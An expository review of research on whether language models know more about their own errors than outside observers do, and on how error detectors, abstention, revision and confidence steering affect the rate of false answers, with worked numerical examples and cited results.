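A person or another model without access to DeepSeek-V3 could have predicted that it would make up a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, because few texts mention the birthdays of computer scientists. Similarly, a probe that predicts a model's errors from its activations may have learned only which questions are hard for any model.

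To test whether a model knows more about its errors than an observer does, researchers predict model A's correctness once from A and once from another model, B. If the predictions from B are just as good, the predictions rely on knowledge about the questions. If the predictions from A are better, A may have privileged knowledge, which is information in its internal states about its own correctness that an outside model cannot recover. The idea of privileged knowledge comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without observing your own behaviour.

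The analogy is imperfect because anyone with a copy of a model can run it on the same question and read every activation. The comparison therefore needs a limit on what the outsider may do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a man who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer is not introspecting, because anyone else could read the same thermometer.

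### Two models judging each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two models of similar size, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. One version of each predictor read only the question, and the other also read the answer. The table shows the AUROCs.

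| Whose answers | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that knows the right answer can recognise a wrong one from either model. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%.

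In the question-only version, which removes most of this benefit, the two models did about equally well. AUROC is a better guide here than accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise. Accuracy was 77.6% when Llama predicted its own correctness and 78.2% when Qwen predicted Llama's, but always predicting that Llama would be right would also score about 78%. Qwen's AUROC was higher than Llama's by 0.031 on Qwen's answers and by 0.006 on Llama's. There may be a small advantage for self-prediction, but with about 3,500 test questions a difference of this size could be due to chance.

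Fine-tuning might have hidden a model's natural ability to predict its own correctness, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but it was worse at predicting its own correctness (AUROC 0.79) than that of the other four (0.82 to 0.84).

If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor might learn more from other models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. This general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867 on Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. Across all eight models, it beat predictors trained on a single model's record by an average of 0.041. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on that model.

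The general predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers as each specific one, so some of its lead may come from having more data. But the extra data were mostly about other models, and they could help only if models tend to fail in similar ways. Most of what the predictor learned was apparently about questions and answers in general, since removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, in a version that read only the chosen option.

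### Questions on which models disagree

A model may have privileged knowledge of its errors even if an outside observer predicts them equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that agreement between models can hide this knowledge. They trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), using three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Each probe used a model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether the target model would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's own activations, and an external probe used those of another model given the same question.

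On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over external probes. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better.

However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Someone who knew which of 1,000 factual questions Llama would get right, but nothing about Gemma, could predict the same results for Gemma and be correct about 800 times. An external probe can similarly pick up Llama's private information about itself and use it in place of Gemma's.

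Ashuach and colleagues therefore evaluated the probes separately on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but trained them on all kinds of questions. Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong on the questions used for this evaluation, so an external probe trained only on them could learn to predict Llama's correctness and reverse the prediction. Llama's private information would then again look like information about Gemma.

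On the factual questions where the models disagreed, self-probes beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, apparently meaning that the self-probes closed that share of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a version of the test that also used a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the advantage was mostly between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. There it was reliable on TriviaQA and HotPotQA but weaker on Mintaka. Self-probes had no advantage on maths problems.

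These differences are small, and the probes being compared are poor detectors. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the best external probe on the questions where the models disagreed, compared with about 0.75 and 0.73 on all questions. Both probes fall close to chance (0.5) once the question difficulty that the models share is removed.

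The test also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's activations contain a sign that Llama will fail, a probe trained on all questions learns that this sign usually means Gemma will fail too. On questions where the two models disagree, the sign means the opposite, so the probe's rule fails. This could explain part of the gap even if Gemma's activations contained no private information. Llama's activations would still have to contain some, so the result is fairly good evidence that private information exists. It is weaker evidence of how much an observer would gain by having it.

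In factual tasks, the self-probes' advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and then grew. At the best layer, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.03 to 0.08 for the three main models. This pattern fits the idea that a model's private information concerns whether it has retrieved a fact from memory, since all models can read the name in a question but differ in what they have stored about it.

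In maths, no layer gave a consistent advantage, so averaging over layers had not hidden one. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, external probes usually did better, although the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. But their probes read the activations before the model began its written reasoning, so a model could still have private information about mistakes in that reasoning after making them.

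Even the factual signal is mostly about the subject of the question. Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns in each question and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On TriviaQA and HotPotQA, these probes retained about three quarters of the original probes' advantage over chance. An observer can often tell how well known a person or place is without seeing the model's activations.

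### Choosing a strong enough observer

A model can appear to have private knowledge of its errors when it is compared with a weak observer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. Its probes used the activations for the question and the first 48 tokens of a reply, in cases where the reply had not yet stated an answer. They predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, a fine-tuned language model given the same text predicted better than the surface features did, and across questions the activations had no clear advantage over it. The activations did still help to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

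Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, predicted these labels as well as the models or better. Earlier studies had taken the models' success at this task as a sign of introspection.

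It is also unclear whether correctness probes detect correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that the two usually agree. To separate them, Lu collected wrong answers that a model judged right and right answers that it judged wrong. When the model was confident in these mistaken judgements, ordinary correctness probes often ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. The part of the signal that transferred best between maths and factual questions also followed the model's judgement.

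Privileged knowledge of this kind would be knowledge of what the model believes. It could help detect made-up birthdays, which the model may itself judge doubtful, but not a false belief, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, if the model judged it to be true.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The evidence for self-knowledge is stronger when a model predicts what it will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models how they would reply to hypothetical prompts. For instance, a model might be asked for the second character of the country it would name after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The models had to answer without first writing out the reply or any reasoning.

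Before training, the models did little better at predicting their own behaviour than always guessing the most common result. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, 17 percentage points more often than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its self-predictions changed accordingly, without any new examples of self-prediction.

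Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by simulating itself. It could work out its reply internally, as it normally would, and then identify its second character. But models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not improve their performance on related tests of self-awareness.

A model's advantage over one outside model may also reflect how different the two are. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with no special training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its replies with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. If the models could introspect, each one's replies should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the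 same model trained from a different random start, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that. This objection applies to Binder and colleagues' main comparison, because Llama and GPT-4o are not very similar models.

Explanations provide another test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement of a similar case, with and without the explanation. The GPT-5 models' own explanations eliminated 35.9% of the second model's mistakes, compared with 31.7% for explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to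 4.3 percentage points.

That advantage is consistent, but another model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, even though they don't reason before answering, so the advantage doesn't come only from a model seeing its own reasoning. The other explanations all came from models in different families, so the test doesn't show whether another model from the same family would have done just as well.

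### Why the findings need not conflict

Models seem to have an advantage in predicting their behaviour and almost none in predicting their errors. This makes sense because a model's answer depends on the model and the prompt, so a model that can simulate itself has an advantage in predicting that answer. Whether the answer is right also depends on the world, and a model has no better access to the world than another model trained on similar text. By simulating its answer, DeepSeek-V3 could have predicted that it would give 3 July as Kalai's birthday, but not that the date was wrong.

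A simulation might show that several dates were about equally likely, which would be a useful warning. An observer can get the same warning by asking the question three times, but this takes more computation. Under the definition based on computation, the simulation could therefore count as introspection, even though the observer ends up with the same information.

Factual recall falls between these cases. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, and two models of similar size may have stored different facts. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage in factual recall. The explanation is an inference from several separate studies, but it also fits a case where models lacked self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports that models identified their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better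 than they identified another model's. Temperature is applied after the network computes its probabilities, so there is little reason to expect the activations to reflect it except through the text already written.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of the self-prediction experiments. It concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this advantage doesn't show awareness of their own processing. A model can have privileged access without a separate process that monitors its thinking, as Singh and colleagues also argue.

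### Using an outside detector

For reducing false answers, it matters little whether a detector works from inside or outside the model. On full test sets, which resemble ordinary use more than a set of disagreements does, outside predictors did about as well as self-prediction, and stronger outside models often did better. With Xiao and colleagues' general predictor, Llama3-70B could answer 30% more questions at a 5% error rate than it could using its own confidence. That baseline was weak, as Llama's untrained confidence had an AUROC of only 0.584, but the predictor was also much smaller than Llama, with 8 billion parameters.

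An outside detector may need graded answers from a new dataset before its confidence is accurate there. When Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, it still ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average. Recalibrating it with 5% of TriviaQA reduced the average error to three points. Probes on a model's own activations also need graded answers, so this requirement is hardly a reason to prefer them to outside detectors.

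Privileged knowledge therefore matters more for understanding what kind of system a model is than for how often it misleads people. It might matter more in practice for a model trained on material absent from other models' training data, such as a company's internal documents. An outside model would have little basis for predicting which facts the first model had learned, at least until somebody graded some of that model's answers.

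## What an error detector does to the rate of false answers

A model that abstains whenever an error detector flags its answer can avoid four fifths of its false answers, if the detector is about as good as the better ones described above. The model will also withhold some right answers, and when errors are rare it may withhold about 25 of them for each error it prevents. Correcting flagged answers instead of withholding them works much less well, unless the task's answers are easy to check.

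### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than 0 only if

p > L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call L/(1 + L) the correctness threshold, t. If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives.

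The rule only works if the confidence is accurate near the threshold. Suppose L is 3 and a model has 80% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. It will give those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each, when abstaining would have lost none.

Letting a classifier abstain, now called selective classification, is an idea much older than language models. Rabanser and Papernot credit it to Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters and published his analysis in 1957, and to El-Yaniv and others, who developed it further in 2010. A selective classifier combines a classifier, which produces an answer, with a function that scores how likely the answer is to be right. It gives the answer if the score reaches a cut-off and abstains otherwise. Raising the cut-off lowers the coverage, the share of questions answered. The curve of error against coverage shows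 what share of the given answers are wrong at each level of coverage.

### One detector and 1,000 questions

Suppose a model would answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 400 wrongly. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.80. The table compares a model that never abstains, one that abstains on every flagged answer, and one that abstains just as often but at random.

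| | Never abstains | Abstains when flagged | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 480 | 336 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 80 | 224 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 440 | 440 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 8% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 40% | 14% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 15% | 34% |

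The detector lowers accuracy from 60% to 48%, so it makes the model worse by a measure that counts only right answers. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the model scores 600 − 400L points without the detector and 480 − 80L with it, so the detector raises the score if L is greater than 0.375. The threshold rule gives the same result, because 27% of the flagged answers (120 of 440) are right, and t exceeds 27% when L exceeds 0.375.

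If L is greater than 6, the model should abstain on everything, because even the unflagged answers are right only 86% of the time. A user for whom errors are that harmful needs a detector that misses fewer of them.

### Three hallucination rates

Any of the table's last three rows could be called the "hallucination rate". Kalai and colleagues use the share of all questions answered wrongly.

Random abstention uses no information about which answers are wrong, yet it improves two of the three rates. Wrong answers fall from 40% to 22% of all questions, and from 100% to 34% of the questions not answered correctly. The share of given answers that are wrong stays at 40%.

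The rate of false answers among questions not answered correctly is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is reasonable to measure, but the rate is 100% for any model that never abstains and makes at least one error, however accurate the model is. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, although it gives nine times as many false answers.

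The rate among answers given has a different weakness. A model could bring it down to 0% by answering one very easy question and abstaining on the other 999, so the rate is informative only alongside the coverage. In the worked example, 14% of the answers given with the detector are false, at a coverage of 56%.

### Rare errors and long answers

The same detector is much less useful for a model that makes only 10 errors in 1,000 answers. It flags 8 of the errors, but also 198 of the 990 right answers, so only 8 of its 206 flags are correct. Abstaining on all 206 reduces wrong answers from 10 to 2 and right answers from 990 to 792. This is worthwhile only if L is greater than 24.75. The AUROC is still 0.80, because it does not depend on how common errors are.

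As models improve, they therefore need detectors with fewer false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could flag at most 8 of the 990 right answers, or less than 1%. Alternatively, a flag could trigger a less drastic response than abstention, such as a web search. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary search, and checking only the 206 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 could still catch 8 of the 10 errors.

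Small error rates also add up in long answers. If each statement in a biography has a 1% chance of being false, and errors occur independently, a biography with 50 statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false statement. Removing the flagged statements would reduce this to about 10%, but would also remove about 10 true statements. To bring the chance below 5% without removing anything, the error rate per statement would have to fall to about 0.1%.

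Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a biography with the wrong employer may also have the wrong city. If errors cluster, fewer biographies contain an error, but those biographies contain more errors.

### What separates a real detector from an ideal one

With an ideal score, a selective classifier would give all its right answers before any wrong ones. If its accuracy at full coverage is a, it would make no errors until coverage reached a. At any higher coverage c, its accuracy would be a/c. For the worked example, the table shows the share of given answers that are wrong. To reach a coverage other than 56%, the model chooses at random among answers that the detector treats alike.

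| Coverage | Ideal score | The detector | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| 56% | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the difference between the ideal and the actual accuracy at a given coverage the selective classification gap. At a coverage of 56%, the detector's gap is 14 percentage points. They trace such gaps to five sources:

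- Noise in the question: the input doesn't determine the right answer, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong.
- A weak model: the classifier gives worse answers than the input allows.
- Ranking error: the score puts some answers above others that are more likely to be right.
- Limited data: a small number of graded answers makes the cut-off and the measured accuracy imprecise.
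- Practical problems, mainly incomplete training and new inputs that differ from the training data.

Rabanser and Papernot present the gap as at most the sum of five such terms, but the list is more useful as a checklist than as a formula. They acknowledge that the terms interact, since a stronger model often ranks its answers better too. As they define the terms, the sum can also be smaller than the gap. Suppose the right answer is "yes" in an unpredictable 30% of cases, and a classifier always says "yes". At a coverage of 30%, the gap is 0.7, but the terms for noise, a weak model and ranking add up to 0.3. The bound holds again if the term for a weak model measures how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible one, which adds 0.4 here.

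A large ranking error also does not mean that a better detector is possible. A factual question has one fixed answer, so the formula counts the whole 14-point gap in the worked example as ranking error. But if the remaining errors come from guessing at facts the model never learned, nothing in the model can separate the lucky guesses from the wrong ones.

Most of the experiments used images, but Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on two Gemma 3 language models. They scored each answer to a multiple-choice question by the probability of its first token. On MMLU, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them,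 so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are simply hard.

Combining five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model narrowed the gap, but better calibration did not. Accurate confidence can help a user choose the right cut-off on the curve, but the curve itself can improve only if the answers are ordered differently.

### From detecting an error to correcting it

A detector could in principle raise accuracy as well as prevent false answers, if the model replaced each flagged answer with a right one. This requires the model to find a better answer, except on yes/no questions, where it can switch to the other one.

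An experiment with GPT-4 shows how much harder it is to correct false answers than to withhold them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the model 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, without letting it look anything up. It answered 49 correctly. They then had it revise its answers up to twice, using the answer key to stop it as soon as an answer was right. The answer key served as a perfect detector, but only 59 answers ended up right. Revising therefore removed 10 of the 51 false answers, while abstaining with the same detector would have prevented all of them.

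### Choosing among several answers

One way to correct an answer is to sample several and choose the best. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They had GPT-5 answer each question twice and then compare the two answers. When it abstained on questions where its answers were inconsistent, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. When it was told to choose the better answer and never abstain, its accuracy rose only from 50% to 51%. The three other models in the test, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, also gained only 1 or 2 percentage points.

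Choosing between two answers can help only if exactly one is right and the model recognises which. Abstaining when the answers differ avoids a false answer even if both are wrong. For example, two guesses at Kalai's birthday would probably differ, but neither is likely to be right.

Sampling several answers can help more with maths problems. Huang and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-3.5, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 76.7% of them with a single answer, 82.5% when they took the most common of three answers, and 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another's answers reached only 83.0% with nine responses. Taking the most common answer, known as self-consistency, doesn't require judging which answer is right, but it works only if the right answer appears more often than any wrong one, so it cannot correct errors that a model repeats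 in nearly every sample.

### Revising an answer without outside help

A model can also look at its own answer again and revise it, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback. Revision can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones. Let a be the accuracy before revision, F the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and S the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is then

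a(1 − S) + (1 − a)F.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each round of revision corrects the same share F of wrong answers and spoils the same share S of right ones, accuracy moves towards F/(F + S), whatever the starting accuracy. If F is 15% and S is 5%, for example, the limit is 75%. After one round, a model that was 60% accurate would improve to 63%, but one that was 90% accurate would drop to 87%. For the same F, a more accurate model therefore needs a lower S for revision to be worthwhile.

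Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets. Accuracy over five rounds closely followed the curve they had calculated from a single round. But their prompt only repeated the question, so the test gives little evidence of whether the models recognised their errors. The formula also assumes that later errors are as easy to correct as earlier ones, which may be false on tasks where a model corrects the easy ones first.

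The early evidence on self-correction was mostly negative. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy usually fell when models revised their answers without the answer key. One round of revision reduced GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 91.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to look for problems can push it towards a different option, and conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. It found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few unusually suitable tasks.

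More recent results are better, especially on tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers once. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.1, with F and S calculated from the published counts. Solving a SAT problem means finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions.

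| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected (F) | Right answers spoiled (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

On SAT, the model could detect errors by putting its values into the formula, so it corrected most of its wrong answers and almost never changed a right one to a wrong one. The other four models also improved on SAT. Among the BBEH tasks, the average gain was larger on those that two language models had rated easier to verify.

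The improvement on HLE is weak evidence that DeepSeek recognised its mistakes, because choosing at random among six other options would correct about as many errors. The model changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with. With these values of F and S, repeated revision could not raise accuracy beyond about 22%.

Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single first answer, not with voting over an equal number of answers. Huang and colleagues had insisted on the comparison with voting because revision uses extra computation. The SAT gains are large enough that better checking is still the most plausible explanation, but some of the smaller gains might come from having a second try.

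Revising answers without selecting the ones likely to be wrong can also do harm. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

### Why models revise so few of their errors

Reasoning models often check an answer before they present it, but this rarely changes the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did after first reaching a possible answer to problems from five maths datasets. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

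Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a model's first complete answer, so their count leaves out any calculation the model corrected earlier. Their result therefore does not show that reasoning models rarely detect mistakes. Confirming an answer may also improve a model's confidence estimate without changing the answer.

Another explanation is that models can recognise errors but often don't check their own text for them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this difference by 89.3%.

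But these were planted mistakes, some as obvious as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the prompt is therefore unlikely to fix most real errors.

Even a model that recognises an error may be unable to correct it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong answers to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of them as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and corrected 29%. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% on detection. The 82% may therefore partly reflect a tendency to call answers wrong.

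Identifying the faulty step can help if the model picks the right one. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models divided their reasoning into separate steps, picked out the first faulty step and restarted from just before it. They reached the right answer two to four times as often when the part they kept was free of errors as when it still contained one. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer errors when given their own hints about where the error was. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints, up from 5 without them, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Poor hints may have kept the first two models focused on the wrong step.

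Outside sources can supply facts that a model never learned. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that methods using these sources improved results more steadily than methods relying on the model alone.

### Revising only the flagged answers

A detector can make revision safer by limiting it to answers that are probably wrong. In the worked example, revising all 1,000 answers raises accuracy only if F is more than 1.5 times S, because there are 600 right answers to spoil and 400 wrong ones to correct. If only the flagged answers are revised, F only has to exceed 0.375 times S, because that group contains 120 right answers and 320 wrong ones. With the values for DeepSeek on multiple-choice BBEH questions, revising every answer would lower accuracy, but revising only the flagged ones would raise it. With the HLE values, both would lower accuracy.

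Now suppose the model revises the 440 flagged answers, and that the values from the open-ended BBEH questions also hold for these answers. It would give about 662 right answers and 338 wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 66%, but it would still answer 34% of all questions falsely, compared with 8% if it abstained on the flagged ones. Under the scoring rule, revising is better than abstaining only if L is less than about 0.7.

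## Whether models act on the signal they have

The calculations about abstention assumed that a model withholds every answer a detector flags. Without such a rule, the model itself decides whether to answer, and information it has about a likely error may not affect that decision. In experiments, models tend to abstain when their confidence is low, but confidence often affects the decision less than it should, and the wording of the prompt can matter more.

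### Four experiments on confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 are Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

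In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four options. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often answers with that probability are right. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advised the model to play safe. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase, when it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would abstain on. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer, and ten more percentage points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to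 abstain. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, rather than switching from always to never at a strict cut-off.

The table compares these results with what GPT-4o would have achieved by abstaining equally often at random.

| Share of all questions | Cannot abstain | Can abstain | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.6% |
| Wrong answers | 36.3% | 13.4% | 15.8% |
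| Abstentions | 0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

The option to abstain reduced wrong answers by 22.9 percentage points, but random abstention would have reduced them by 20.5. Abstaining when GPT-4o's confidence was lowest could have worked much better. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that also held here, giving the same number of answers but choosing the most confident ones would have made at least 81% of them right, instead of 69%. The misleading warning may explain part of the shortfall, since it directed the model to look for defective questions as well as gaps in its knowledge.

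To test whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, in the third phase. They selected 25 questions on which the model was much more confident in its answer than in the option to abstain, and 25 on which the gap was small. It had answered all 50 correctly. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

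Steering might change the model's confidence or how readily it abstains at a given confidence. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step, attributed 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to the change in readiness to abstain.

These percentages are less informative than they seem because "confidence" in this analysis includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma always picked its most probable option. Changing that probability therefore changes abstention almost by definition. The two sets of questions used to find the steering direction also differed in this probability (12% against 27%), although they differed more in confidence in the answer (64% against 29%). The experiment clearly shows that researchers can control abstention by changing something inside Gemma, but it is weaker evidence that they changed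 the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Gemma's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.62. When steering made the model answer only 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%.

In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. According to the fitted curve, when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. It should never have abstained at that threshold, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

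Other models departed from the instructions in different ways. If a model compares its confidence directly with the threshold, one point of confidence offsets one point of threshold. The figure was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma rarely abstained with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at the highest threshold.

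Even without a stated threshold, abstention rates in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Their conclusion that models use confidence to decide whether to abstain therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

In all four models, the confidence they stated in words also helped to predict abstention, even after accounting for the probabilities of the options. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's activations contained no further information about correctness that predicted abstention, so its decisions seem to have followed its confidence, even when that confidence was mistaken.

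### A late correction inside the network

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They used unanswerable questions, such as ones about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and explicitly excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Their findings may therefore not apply to mistakes like giving a false birthday for Kalai.

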